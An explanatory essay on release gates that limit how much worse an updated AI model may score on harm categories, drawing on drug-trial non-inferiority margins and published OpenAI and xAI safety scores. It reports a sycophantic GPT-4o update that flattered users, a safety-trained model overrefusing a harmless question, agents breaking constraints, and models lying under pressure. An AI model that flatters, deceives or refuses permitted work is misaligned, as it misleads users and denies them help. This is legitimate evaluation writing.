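# Setting Limits in Advance on How Much Worse a Model Update May Behave

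## What a regression budget is and what it is measured on

A regression budget is a set of limits on how much worse an updated AI model may behave than the version it replaces. The developer writes down one limit for each kind of harm, such as encouraging self-harm or helping extremists, before seeing the new version's test results. If the new version exceeds any limit, users keep the old version. "Regression" here is the software term for a change for the worse from one version to the next, not the statistical method.

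Such limits are necessary because an update can make a model worse in some ways, and a developer can't keep the improvements and discard the rest. The way developers make an update helps explain both problems.

### How a model changes after its release

The model behind a chatbot can change several times in a year while the chatbot keeps its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after an update went wrong, gives an unusually full account of how such changes are made. In roughly a year, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Each began with new post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant. The model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers, a set of reward signals scores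 them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct, others whether it is safe or whether users like it, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. Engineers often test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one updated model.

OpenAI's update of April 25, 2025 seems to have gone wrong because of how its changes combined. It included a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

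No one had set out to trade candor for likability, but all the signals adjust the same network, so training one behavior can change others. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, showed this in a controlled experiment. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on conversations whose answers they had rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. Across four tests of factual and medical knowledge and of resistance to falsehoods, the share of wrong answers rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user's message expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. Two of the models, retrained on cold answers instead, did about as well as the originals or better, so the warmth caused the extra errors, not the retraining itself. Scores on standard tests of knowledge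 and mathematics mostly held, and the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer who checked only those results would have missed the problem.

Safety training has side effects. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that learned to refuse dangerous requests but then also balked at "What are the toughest questions in the world?", which its earlier version had answered well. Newer models also don't reliably behave better overall. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Misbehavior fell in five families and rose in four, though the researchers base their claim on only two of the increases, in the Grok and GPT families.

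### The terms, with an invented example

A harm category is a class of unwanted behavior the developer measures separately. Each category has a stored set of test prompts, and a grader, usually another language model, checks each output against the developer's policy. The pass rate is the share of prompts on which the output breaks no policy, and the violation rate is one minus the pass rate. The incumbent is the version now in use, and the candidate is the update the developer may release.

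Suppose a small company tests three categories:

| Category | Incumbent pass rate | Candidate pass rate | Change (points) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 90.0% | 96.0% | +6.0 | 0.5 |
| Extremism | 96.0% | 95.2% | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 88.0% | 85.5% | −2.5 | 2.0 |

The margin is the largest loss in pass rate that the company will accept in a category, and the three margins are its regression budget for this release. A release gate is the rule for deciding from the scores whether to release the model. If the gate requires every loss to stay within its margin, the company blocks this candidate even though the average pass rate rose from 91.3% to 92.2%. The pass rate for emotional reliance fell by 2.5 points, which is more than its 2-point margin.

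The company could instead have set floors, which are minimum pass rates that every release must meet, whatever the incumbent scores. With a floor of 85% in all three categories, it would release the same candidate that it rejected under the regression budget.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, put the margin rule in general form. Write *D* for the candidate's expected score minus the incumbent's in some category, and *ε* for that category's margin. The candidate is acceptable only if

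*D* ≥ −*ε* in every category.

Because the rule applies to every category, a six-point gain on self-harm cannot offset a loss on emotional reliance. The incumbent always satisfies the rule, since it differs from itself by zero, so the developer always has a model to fall back on. Zhang and colleagues also require the developer to choose the margins before looking at the deciding test results, and to return to the exact incumbent if the candidate fails. Their gate also has to allow for chance, since a score on a sample of prompts is only an estimate. Other designs add a third outcome. The gate that Han, Jung and Lee propose in *SURE* can release, block or escalate an update.

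### Thirteen scores from October 2025

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, with a version meant to respond better to people in distress. More than three weeks later, it published the test pass rates of the new version and the August 15 version in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the model's safety report.

| Category | August 15 | October 3 | Change (points) |
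|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 | +65.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | +46.9 |
| Sexual/exploitative | 0.785 | 0.910 | +12.5 |
| Self-harm/instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | +8.5 |
| Illicit/nonviolent | 0.720 | 0.800 | +8.0 |
| Self-harm/intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | +5.9 |
| Non-violent hate | 0.800 | 0.853 | +5.3 |
| Harassment/threatening | 0.653 | 0.706 | +5.3 |
| Sexual/minors | 0.906 | 0.959 | +5.3 |
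| Illicit/violent | 0.782 | 0.834 | +5.2 |
| Personal data | 0.876 | 0.908 | +3.2 |
| Hate/threatening | 0.780 | 0.791 | +1.1 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 | −0.8 |

Twelve categories improved, two of them enormously, and extremism slipped. Should that slip have blocked the release?

Most people's first reaction is probably that a fall of 0.8 points should not block the update. On a set of 1,000 prompts, that would mean eight more failures. The August version had failed almost three in four of the mental health prompts, while the October version failed about one in fourteen. Blocking the update would have left people in distress with the August version until OpenAI had a better candidate.

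The slip looks less trivial as a change in the failure rate. The violation rate on extremism rose from 6.7% to 7.5%, about one-eighth more failures, in a category where a bad answer can hurt people who have never used the chatbot. A company that decides after seeing the scores will nearly always have some gain to point to, and here OpenAI had an excellent one. Its addendum gives no margin for any category. A one-point margin written down in September would have allowed this release, while a half-point margin would have blocked it. This case already raises the hard question about regression budgets: whether a developer should bind itself in advance to a limit that might block an update as good as this one, and if so, what kind of limit.

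OpenAI had no tests for emotional reliance or mental health when the August version launched, and ran them on that version afterwards, so a budget written in August could not have set a limit for either. OpenAI also built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. That choice was bound to make the August scores low, and it probably explains some of the jump. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44 and the rate of made-up answers rose from 0.49 to 0.52. Those losses are larger in points than the one on extremism, but a budget that covered only the 13 harm categories would not have counted them.

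These numbers measure performance on deliberately difficult tests, not the rate of harm in ordinary use. OpenAI's companion post, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), explains that the company's testers pick examples likely to draw out a bad response, because a test that every version passes can't show improvement. The conversations in question are also rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A score of 0.925 on extremism therefore means that the model failed on 7.5% of a set of prompts chosen to make it fail, not that 7.5% of real conversations on the subject go wrong. Such a set is still good for comparing two versions if both face the same prompts, but a one-point margin doesn't show how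 many real conversations would be affected.

### Where the idea comes from

The statistical half of the idea comes from medicine. When a disease already has an effective treatment that prevents serious harm, giving some patients a placebo would usually be unethical, so a company tests its new drug against the existing one. In a non-inferiority trial, it tries to show that the new drug is "not materially worse than the control", as the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) puts it. The company fixes a margin *M* in advance. If *C* is the effect of the existing drug and *T* that of the new one, the trial succeeds only when the data rule out a loss *C* − *T* as large as *M*. A small, noisy trial that finds no difference therefore doesn't show non-inferiority. The margin rule applies the same test to models, with the incumbent as the existing drug and the candidate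 as the new one. The match is imperfect because the FDA guidance excludes drug safety and concerns how much benefit a new drug may give up, while a regression budget concerns how much harm a new model may add. However, a newer draft from EMA, the European medicines regulator, does list "non-inferiority of risk profiles" among the aims of such trials.

The word "budget" comes from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. Product developers want to ship new code quickly, while reliability engineers want fewer outages. Google's *Embracing Risk* describes how the company's teams resolve this by agreeing on a target, for example that 99.999% of requests in a quarter should succeed. The remaining 0.001% is the error budget. An incident that makes 0.0002% of requests fail uses a fifth of it, and once the budget is used up, releases stop for a while.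 *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) puts this into a written rule, under which a service that exceeds its budget over four weeks gets no changes except urgent fixes and security patches. According to Google, the main benefit is that the budget gives both teams a common incentive and takes the politics out of their negotiation. But an error budget uses live traffic to compare the service with a fixed target, not with last month's version. It also limits failures that have already happened, whereas a release gate has to act on a forecast. In those respects it is closer to a continuously checked floor than to a margin.

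Machine learning researchers approached the problem through negative flips, which are cases that an old model gets right and its successor gets wrong. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) brought the measure from image recognition to language models. They replaced BERT, an early language model, with various alternatives on standard classification tasks. On one task, spotting duplicate questions, a larger BERT gained 0.35 points of accuracy, but 2.82% of the answers flipped from right to wrong, eight times the gain. Across seven tasks, retraining the same model with only a different random seed flipped between about 2% and 11% of answers from right to wrong. Xie and colleagues also framed the update as an optimization problem, maximizing the new model's accuracy while keeping its negative flips below a constant. That constant is a simple regression budget.

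Negative flips also occur in later models. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) found them in updates of the Llama, Vicuna and Phi models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports that Qwen3 scored 3.1 points higher than Qwen2.5 on grade-school math problems but failed 31 of the 1,196 problems that Qwen2.5 had solved. In the paper's most lopsided case, an update of the Mistral model gained 1.8 points on a harder math test but failed 248 of the 449 problems its predecessor had solved.

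A change in pass rate is the net effect of new failures and repairs. The 0.8-point drop on extremism could come from eight new failures per thousand prompts and no repairs, or from 40 new failures and 32 repairs. A margin on the pass rate treats both cases the same, though the model has changed far more in the second.

### Four positions

People who accept all of this can still disagree about what a developer should commit to. Some would set a margin for each category and block any candidate unless the data show it is within every margin, as Zhang and colleagues propose. Others would set a floor for each category instead of comparing the candidate with the incumbent, so whether 0.925 on extremism passes would not depend on the August version's score. A third group distrusts numbers chosen before anyone has seen the candidate, and would have people weigh all the evidence and decide at the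 time of release. A fourth would give each category a severity weight, which measures how bad a violation in that category is compared with one in another, so that a large enough gain on mental health could offset a small loss on extremism.

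## The case for a fixed margin in each category

If OpenAI's October 2025 update had lost 1.8 points on extremism instead of 0.8, its defenders could have cited the same gain on mental health and sounded nearly as reasonable. The main argument for fixing margins in advance is that nobody can fit them to scores they haven't seen. EMA's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) strongly discourages changing a margin afterwards, because it is hard to convince anyone that the results didn't drive the change. Even if a company has a good reason to raise its extremism margin from half a point to one point on the day the scores arrive, its own staff can't tell whether that reason is an excuse.

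A fixed margin also holds every team to the same limit, whether it is releasing a much-awaited feature or a minor fix, and a senior sponsor can't get either team extra room. A team that knows before training that a 2-point loss on emotional reliance will block its release can add training data for that category, instead of being left to argue after training.

A separate margin for each category also limits how much one group can lose for the sake of another. The October update helped people in distress, but a worse answer on extremism might hurt a mostly different group.

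Finally, testers need a margin to work out how many prompts to use. Zhang and colleagues calculate this number for a very cautious test, which assumes only that every score lies between 0 and 1. The test needs about 6,658 prompts per category to reduce its allowance for chance to 3 points. The number grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a 1-point margin would require about nine times as many prompts, or 60,000. Sharper tests need fewer prompts, but the number still depends on the margin.

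### From candidate to release

The procedure that Zhang and colleagues propose runs as follows:

1. Keep an exact copy of the incumbent. Write down the categories, the scoring method, the margin for each category, and the risk *α* of wrongly releasing a model that exceeds a margin, for example 5%.
2. Search for a good candidate on development data. Here the team may look at scores as often as it likes, retrain, blend old and new versions, and start again.
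3. Freeze one candidate.
4. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same fresh prompts, which played no part in the search, and record the difference on each prompt.
5. Release the candidate only if it passes a non-inferiority test in every category. Otherwise keep the incumbent and end the attempt.
6. Record which model went into service, the sample sizes and the outcome, including any failure.

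The test in step 5 puts the burden of proof on the candidate. Write *D̂* for the measured difference in pass rate and *σ* for its standard error, which says how much *D̂* would vary from one sample of prompts to another. In a simple version of the test, the candidate passes a category if

*D̂* − *zσ* ≥ −*ε*,

where *z* is about 1.645 for a 5% risk. Take the 0.8-point loss on extremism and suppose that its standard error was 0.3 points. The left side is then −0.8 − 1.645 × 0.3, or about −1.3 points. The candidate fails a one-point margin, although its measured loss was smaller than that. To pass with the same measured loss, it would need about six times as many prompts.

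The non-inferiority test gives teams a reason to test thoroughly, though it may seem harsh. Under a no-detected-harm rule, which allows release unless the data show a significant loss, a small, noisy test makes release easier, so a team in a hurry does best by testing as little as possible.

Freezing the candidate and using fresh prompts both guard against luck. The best of 50 candidates on one set of prompts is usually a good model that also happened to suit those prompts. If a team could keep testing candidates on the deciding prompts, one would eventually pass by luck, as the paper's simulations confirm, so a failure ends the attempt. A repaired candidate needs a new set of prompts, unless the team planned for repeated testing from the start.

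In return, the developer gets a guarantee that, over many attempts, the procedure will release a model that exceeds any of its margins at most 5% of the time. The guarantee applies only to the categories, scores and kinds of prompt that the developer chose, so it doesn't cover a harm that nobody listed or users who start asking different things. It also covers only a single update, and tolerated losses can add up over several.

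The procedure has not yet succeeded on real data. Zhang and colleagues tried it on small networks that recognize handwritten digits, treating each digit as a category with a 3-point margin. In one set of five runs, further training raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%. In each run, the search picked a candidate from blends of the old network and the new one, and the gate rejected all five. With only about 36 test images per digit, a candidate had to beat the incumbent by roughly 38 points to pass, which is impossible when the incumbent is already right more than 90% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that the procedure can certify a language model with a realistic number of prompts. Their mathematics shows that the gate keeps bad updates out, but a company would also need it to let enough good ones in.

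### How to choose the number

All of this assumes that the margin has already been chosen. Medicine has the most developed method for choosing one, which the FDA guidance divides into two steps.

The first step is to estimate the whole benefit of the old treatment compared with a placebo. The guidance calls this benefit *M*₁. To be cautious, the company usually takes the low end of the 95% confidence interval from past trials. A new drug that might be worse than the old one by *M*₁ might have no benefit, so the margin can't be larger than *M*₁. The second step is to decide how much of that benefit patients could acceptably lose. This smaller number, *M*₂, is the margin the trial normally uses.

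The FDA illustrates the method with reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack. Past trials showed that the existing drug, streptokinase, cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points. The low-end estimate, 2.1 points, became *M*₁. Doctors judged that a new drug should keep at least half of this benefit, so *M*₂ was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in the death rate that large, and the FDA approved the drug.

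The same reasoning works for pass rates. In the previous section's example, the invented company's incumbent passes 96% of the extremism prompts. The nearest thing to a placebo is the same model without the safety training for that category. Suppose that model passes 84%, and the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point difference runs from 10 to 14 points. *M*₁ is then the lower bound, 10 points, and a candidate whose pass rate is 10 points below the incumbent's may have lost everything the safety training achieved.

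Keeping half of the benefit, as in the heart drug trials, would give a margin of 5 points. The violation rate could then more than double, from 4% to 9%, which few people would tolerate as a side effect of an update. EMA warns against justifying a margin as a fraction of the benefit without considering what losing that much would mean for patients.

So the company has to look at the failures themselves. A 1-point margin allows one more bad answer per 100 difficult prompts, and the candidate keeps at least (10 − 1)/10, or 90%, of the protection. If the company's specialists on extremism would accept one more such answer per 100 but not two, the margin is 1 point. EMA recommends consulting experts and patient representatives, and reviewing earlier trials in which people judged whether a difference of some size mattered. A developer could similarly check which measured losses in its own past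 releases led to trouble after launch.

A drug company that runs a trial without a placebo group has to assume that the old drug still works as well as it did in past trials. A developer that has kept the untreated model can instead measure the incumbent's effect by running the untreated model, the incumbent and the candidate on the same prompts, and no patient goes without treatment. The result also shows whether the prompts can detect a loss of safety training. If the untreated model passes 95.5% of them and the incumbent passes 96%, then *M*₁ is close to zero, and a candidate could lose all its safety training with barely any drop in its pass rate. The FDA makes the equivalent point that if the old drug had no effect in a trial, ruling out even a tiny difference from it is meaningless.

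The margin can be set in percentage points or as a ratio. In OpenAI's August 2025 scores, the violation rate was 6.7% for extremism and 34.7% for threatening harassment, so one more percentage point would have meant 15% more violations in the first category but only 3% more in the second. The FDA faced the same problem with clot-dissolving drugs. As heart attack care improved, fewer people died even without the drugs, so the same relative benefit came to fewer percentage points. The margin for a later drug, tenecteplase, was therefore a ratio. The company had to rule out a death rate 1.14 times that of the existing drug, and the upper limit in its trial was 1.104. A developer could likewise limit the ratio of violation rates. A limit of 1.25 would let a rate of 6.7% rise to 8.4%, but a rate of 1% only to 1.25%. A ratio therefore seems better suited to categories in which failures are rare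 and serious.

It is a mistake to choose a margin just because the available data can support it. EMA rejects the use of "an arbitrary achievable margin". If no feasible trial can rule out a loss that matters, the company should admit that it can't show what it set out to show. Zhang and colleagues likewise want margins to be based on what a loss would mean in use, not on the uncertainty of the candidate proposed for release. But the FDA concedes that large heart trials seldom use a margin below half of the old drug's benefit, even where a stricter one might make medical sense, because the trial would become too big to run. AI developers will feel the same pressure, since halving the margin from one point to half a point takes four times as many prompts.

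### Limits set in advance in medical AI

Makers of medical AI already commit to tests for updates that don't exist yet. A manufacturer in the United States normally needs the FDA's permission for each significant change to a device. Under the agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer can instead submit a plan along with the device, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. According to Healthcare Dive, the agency has authorized such plans in all three of its main routes to market.

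The manufacturer has to state its acceptance criteria in the plan in advance. In the December 2024 version of its guidance, the FDA also asks for test data that are independent of the training and tuning data and generally come from different sites. A manufacturer that doesn't follow its protocol will probably need a new submission. It also can't loosen the plan unless the FDA authorizes the new version.

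These plans show that companies can work under criteria they set before an update exists, at least when an outsider holds the document. They also handle failure sensibly, since a change that falls outside the plan goes to the regulator for review instead of being abandoned. But chatbots are only partly comparable. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and the changes must stay within the device's intended use. A retrained chatbot may behave differently on any subject, and it has no single intended use.

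*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) uses past data to test how an acceptance gate affects error rates. It reduces the role of luck by reusing existing data, whereas Zhang and colleagues require fresh data. The gate usually starts with 1,800 labeled records in three equal parts. It picks the best of 173 possible updates on two of the parts and scores that pick on the third, then repeats this until it has scored a pick on every part. It resamples the combined results 20,000 times to see how much the gain varies, and accepts an update only if the gain exceeds half a point in at least 95% of the resamples. This is stricter than the usual margin because the update must be shown to be better, rather than just not much worse.

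The clinical run covered 12 tasks built from existing records, including mammography screening and intensive care admissions, with 200 trials of each. Sunaryono compared BRIDGE with the naive rule of accepting any update that scores better on the data used to choose it, and checked every accepted update against records set aside at the start. Of the updates the naive rule accepted, 20.0% were not improvements, while all 1,199 that BRIDGE accepted were. However, the records came from only six sources, and the difference across them is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.17). The run was also a second attempt, after an earlier one with a different measure of success failed its own criterion. Better evidence comes from 11 non-clinical datasets not used to develop BRIDGE, where the share of false improvements fell from 19.1% with the naive rule to 1.1% with BRIDGE.

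BRIDGE also accepted far fewer good updates than the naive rule. Per 100 decisions on those 11 datasets, it accepted 24.9 updates that really gained more than half a point, while the naive rule accepted 59.5. All the models were small ones that work on tables of data, and most of the updates moved a decision threshold or blended in another model. The error rates therefore can't be carried over to chatbots, although the trade-off between accepting fewer bad updates and accepting fewer good ones surely can.

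The clinical results also support separate margins, though Sunaryono doesn't make this argument. The measure of success treated one more correct alarm as worth four more false alarms, and every accepted update was an improvement by that measure. Per 1,000 patients, the updates added about 91 correct alarms and 197 false ones, raising the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386. A hospital with a separate margin for false alarms would have noticed the increase and would probably have blocked many of these updates. Whether it should have blocked them depends on whether four to one is the right rate.

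### Is every margin arbitrary?

Someone still has to pick the number, and drug companies and their statisticians objected to this when the FDA published its draft guidance in 2010. EFSPI (2025), a European federation of industry statisticians, called the choice of *M*₂ subjective and "probably in many cases not well-understood". Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the final version kept the concept without a new definition. The FDA itself describes *M*₂ as a matter of clinical judgment.

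EFSPI wanted to drop *M*₂ and require only that a new drug meet *M*₁. But using *M*₁ alone is still a choice of margin, and in the extremism example it would be a bad one, because it would tolerate a loss of almost 10 points.

A company that refuses to set margins still has a limit in practice. If it releases an update that loses 0.8 points on extremism and blocks the next one over a loss of 2 points, its limit seems to lie somewhere in between. Not writing the limit down only makes it harder to check whether it stays the same from month to month.

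The exact figure may also matter less than the complaint suggests. When Sunaryono varied BRIDGE's margin between a quarter of a point and a full point, the share of false improvements changed by less than 2 percentage points. A margin can also be applied with some flexibility. The FDA is strict about *M*₁ but leaves some room for judgment when a result falls slightly short of *M*₂. A developer could likewise make no exceptions for a candidate that may have lost all its protection, but send one that narrowly misses the margin to senior review.

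The reply is flawed, though, because a release shows only that the company accepted a loss in return for the gains that came with it. A company that accepts a 0.8-point loss on extremism to help people in a mental health crisis might refuse the same loss for a slightly friendlier tone. Its decisions show how much of one harm it will accept to reduce another, and a fixed margin is designed to leave out such trade-offs.

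Medical regulators give some weight to a new drug's other advantages. The FDA allows a larger *M*₂ if the drug has shown an important advantage, such as better safety. EMA won't let a company widen its margin for an advantage it only expects, but it may accept a modest loss once the trial has demonstrated the advantage. It also says that meeting the margin doesn't guarantee approval. In medicine, then, the margin sets a standard for the evidence, but people still make the decision. Zhang and colleagues go further and use the margin itself as the decision rule. The best defense of this is probably that an AI developer usually decides on its own release, whereas a drug company has to convince a regulator.

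## The case for fixed floors instead of comparison with the last model

A margin limits the loss from one update, but each new version becomes the incumbent against which the next is compared. Suppose a company tolerates a 2-point loss per update on extremism prompts, and its current model passes 96% of them. The next version may pass 94%, the one after that 92%, and the fifth 86%. The violation rate would then have more than tripled, from 4% to 14%, even though every update stayed within the margin. At the pace of GPT-4o's updates, five updates could take about a year.

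Ten points is the worst case. Under a non-inferiority test, a candidate that has really lost the full 2 points passes at most 5% of the time, so most releases will lose less. But this protection comes from the uncertainty in the test, so it shrinks as testing improves. With a huge set of prompts, a company can show that a loss of 1.9 points is smaller than 2 and release such a model nearly every time.

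Supporters of floors care about how often the model fails, not how much it has changed. People who get dangerous advice are no better off because the previous version gave it just as often. Comparing with the last model also doesn't help if that model was already bad. OpenAI's August 2025 version passed only 27.3% of the mental health prompts, so a rule allowing a 2-point drop would have accepted a successor that passed 25.3%, while a floor of 80% would have ruled out both.

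### Biocreep

Drug researchers call this kind of slide biocreep. Regulators approve drug B because it is at most slightly worse than drug A, then drug C because it is at most slightly worse than B. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, explains that small losses can build up unnoticed when each trial compares a new drug only with the latest one.

How often this happens depends on the conditions. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated 1,000 series of 11 trials for each set of conditions. The first trial in a series compared a drug with a placebo. In each of the next ten, a new drug had to keep at least half the benefit of the current standard drug. Biocreep was rare when each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial. An ineffective drug was approved in at most 6% of series, and in most conditions in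 1% or fewer.

When the share of patients who could benefit from such drugs fell steadily from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last, ineffective drugs won approval in up to 16.3% of series. Much larger trials reduced that only to 10.2%. New drugs got credit for a benefit that the first drug had shown in a different mix of patients.

An AI developer can avoid that problem by rerunning its first model on today's prompts, but it is more vulnerable in another way. Most of these simulations compared each new drug with whichever approved drug looked best, whereas a developer compares a new chatbot with the last version it released.

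Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated that situation for software that classifies patients as sick or healthy. The software was scored separately on recognizing sick patients and recognizing healthy ones. To be approved, an update had to stay within 5 points of its reference on both scores and beat it on at least one. The researchers proposed a long series of updates that each lost 2.5 points on one score and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating which score fell. Each update improved one score, but after two updates both scores were 1.25 points lower.

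When the rule compared each update only with the last approved version, both scores fell from about 79% to about 72%. When an update had to be within the margin of every version approved before it, the scores ended at about 78%. The result shows that requiring each update to bring a real gain won't prevent creep, which matters for chatbots because nearly every update improves something. It doesn't show how common creep is, since Feng and colleagues designed these updates to cause trouble.

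### One category over five versions

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the models that went into ChatGPT that August, includes a series of scores in the category of sexual content involving minors where the choice of reference makes a large difference.

| Version | Pass rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.872 | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.829 | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.991 | 0.9% |
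| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.939 | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.922 | 7.8% |

OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol, the new version for Plus and Pro subscribers, with the June update and concluded that the two performed "comparably" in this category, meaning that the difference was not statistically significant. This meets only the standard of a no-detected-harm rule. Sol's pass rate is 6.9 points lower than the May update's, and its violation rate is more than eight times as high, though Sol is 5 points better than GPT-5.3 Instant.

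Calling this biocreep would be a stretch, because the scores went up as well as down and the last is higher than the first. OpenAI warns that its test results vary somewhat, so part of the fall may be noise, and the May score may have been partly luck. But if the fall is real, a developer that compares a model only with the previous version will see the smallest part of it.

### How to stop the slide

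A fixed floor is the simplest remedy. If every release has to pass at least 90% of the prompts, the pass rate can't fall below 90% however many releases there are, barring errors in testing.

A company can also keep one old version as a fixed reference and run it beside every candidate, so the total loss since that version has to stay within a single margin. The migraine article recommends the medical equivalent, tying margins at least partly to the original placebo-controlled trials. The drawback is that the old version becomes too easy to match. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the software started at about 70% on both scores. The proposed updates improved for a while, then alternated between stretches of decline and improvement. A rule that compared them only with the first version allowed the software to fall back to 74.9% by the end, compared with 79.9% under the rule that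 used every approved version.

A cumulative budget limits the total loss over several releases, for example to 5 points a year. Zhang and colleagues mention this option and the frozen reference but test neither. The company has to decide whether gains refill the budget. If they do, the changes add up to the difference between the newest model and the one at the start of the year, so the budget amounts to a comparison with a frozen reference. If they don't, a model that loses 2 points, regains them and loses them again has used 4 points of its budget while being only 2 points worse. Some measured scores will also fall by chance when the model hasn't changed, and those drops would use up the budget too.

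The risk of error also accumulates across releases. If a company accepts a 5% risk of passing a bad candidate at each release, its risk of passing at least one in five releases can approach 25%. Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk among the releases in advance. A total of 5% would allow 1% for each of the five, and the company would need to test on more prompts to pass an equally good candidate.

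The last remedy is to raise the requirement as the model improves, so that each candidate must come within a margin of the best version so far. Feng and colleagues' rule of comparing an update with every approved version has this effect. But when each proposed update was much better than the last approved version, that rule let improvements through more slowly, and the software averaged 75.3% over the run, against 77.0% when the rule used only the last version. The best of several noisy scores is also likely to overstate how good that version is. A company could guard against this by adopting the same paper's requirement that a version become a new benchmark only if the data show that it is better than the previous benchmark.

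Here is how these standards would have applied to Sol, with invented limits and the scores taken at face value:

| Standard | Lowest pass rate allowed | Result for Sol (0.922) |
|---|---|---|
| June update minus 2 points | 0.919 | Release |
| Floor of 90% | 0.900 | Release |
| GPT-5.3 Instant as frozen reference, minus 2 points | 0.852 | Release |
| Cumulative budget of 5 points since May | 0.941 | Block |
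| Best version so far minus 2 points | 0.971 | Block |

Blocking Sol would have left users with the June update, which scored only 1.7 points better than Sol, unless OpenAI had returned to the May version. The cumulative budget and the best-so-far rule would have helped more in June, when most of the drop in score occurred.

### Who uses which standard

OpenAI's wording suggests that it has a floor. The company tests its models without the extra safeguards used in ChatGPT, to make sure that the model's own behavior "meets our safety bar". But in its August report, OpenAI gives no number for that bar and compares its models with earlier ones.

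xAI, the developer of Grok, did publish numbers. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set two conditions for releasing a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, which xAI had developed with the biosecurity organization SecureBio. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. In pass rates, these are floors of just over 95% and 50%. Such reliance on numbers was unusual. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of 12 developers' policies by an organization that evaluates AI models, only xAI and the coding company Magic stand out for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks.

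The MASK limit also shows how lenient a floor can be. A model that lied 49% of the time would have met it, even if the previous version had lied only 10% of the time. The critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic risks xAI meant to control, a problem that a stricter limit wouldn't fix.

The limits also changed. By April 2026, xAI was measuring deception on a modified version of MASK, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), so new scores may not be comparable with the old limit. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since June 30, still requires the company to find each risk acceptable before release, with a margin of safety. But its section on how xAI makes that decision contains no numerical limit, and the final decision also reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available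 evidence".

The European Union uses comparison for a narrower purpose. The safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which covers risks of large-scale harm such as help with biological weapons, relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the Code, the developer of such a model can skip the full risk assessment otherwise due every six months for its most capable models, and needn't give outside evaluators access to the model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer may also be excused from publishing summaries of its safety framework and model reports.

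The provision therefore determines how much scrutiny a model gets, not whether the developer may release it. Whether it lets small declines accumulate depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a model can be exempt from outside evaluation only if the earlier model has already been shown to comply with the Code, and that similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. If the earlier model went through the full process itself, it works as a frozen reference. If a developer could instead use a model that had been exempted because it resembled a still earlier one, small differences could add up as they do with margins.

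### The trouble with floors

A floor can block an improvement. If OpenAI had required a pass rate of 90% in every category in October 2025, the update would have failed in six of the 13. The August version scored even lower in all six, so the floor would have kept the worse model in service. A margin rule avoids this because the incumbent always satisfies it. A company that prefers floors therefore needs an exception for categories in which the incumbent is already below the floor. Such an exception, for example requiring the candidate to at least improve there, reintroduces comparison with the last model.

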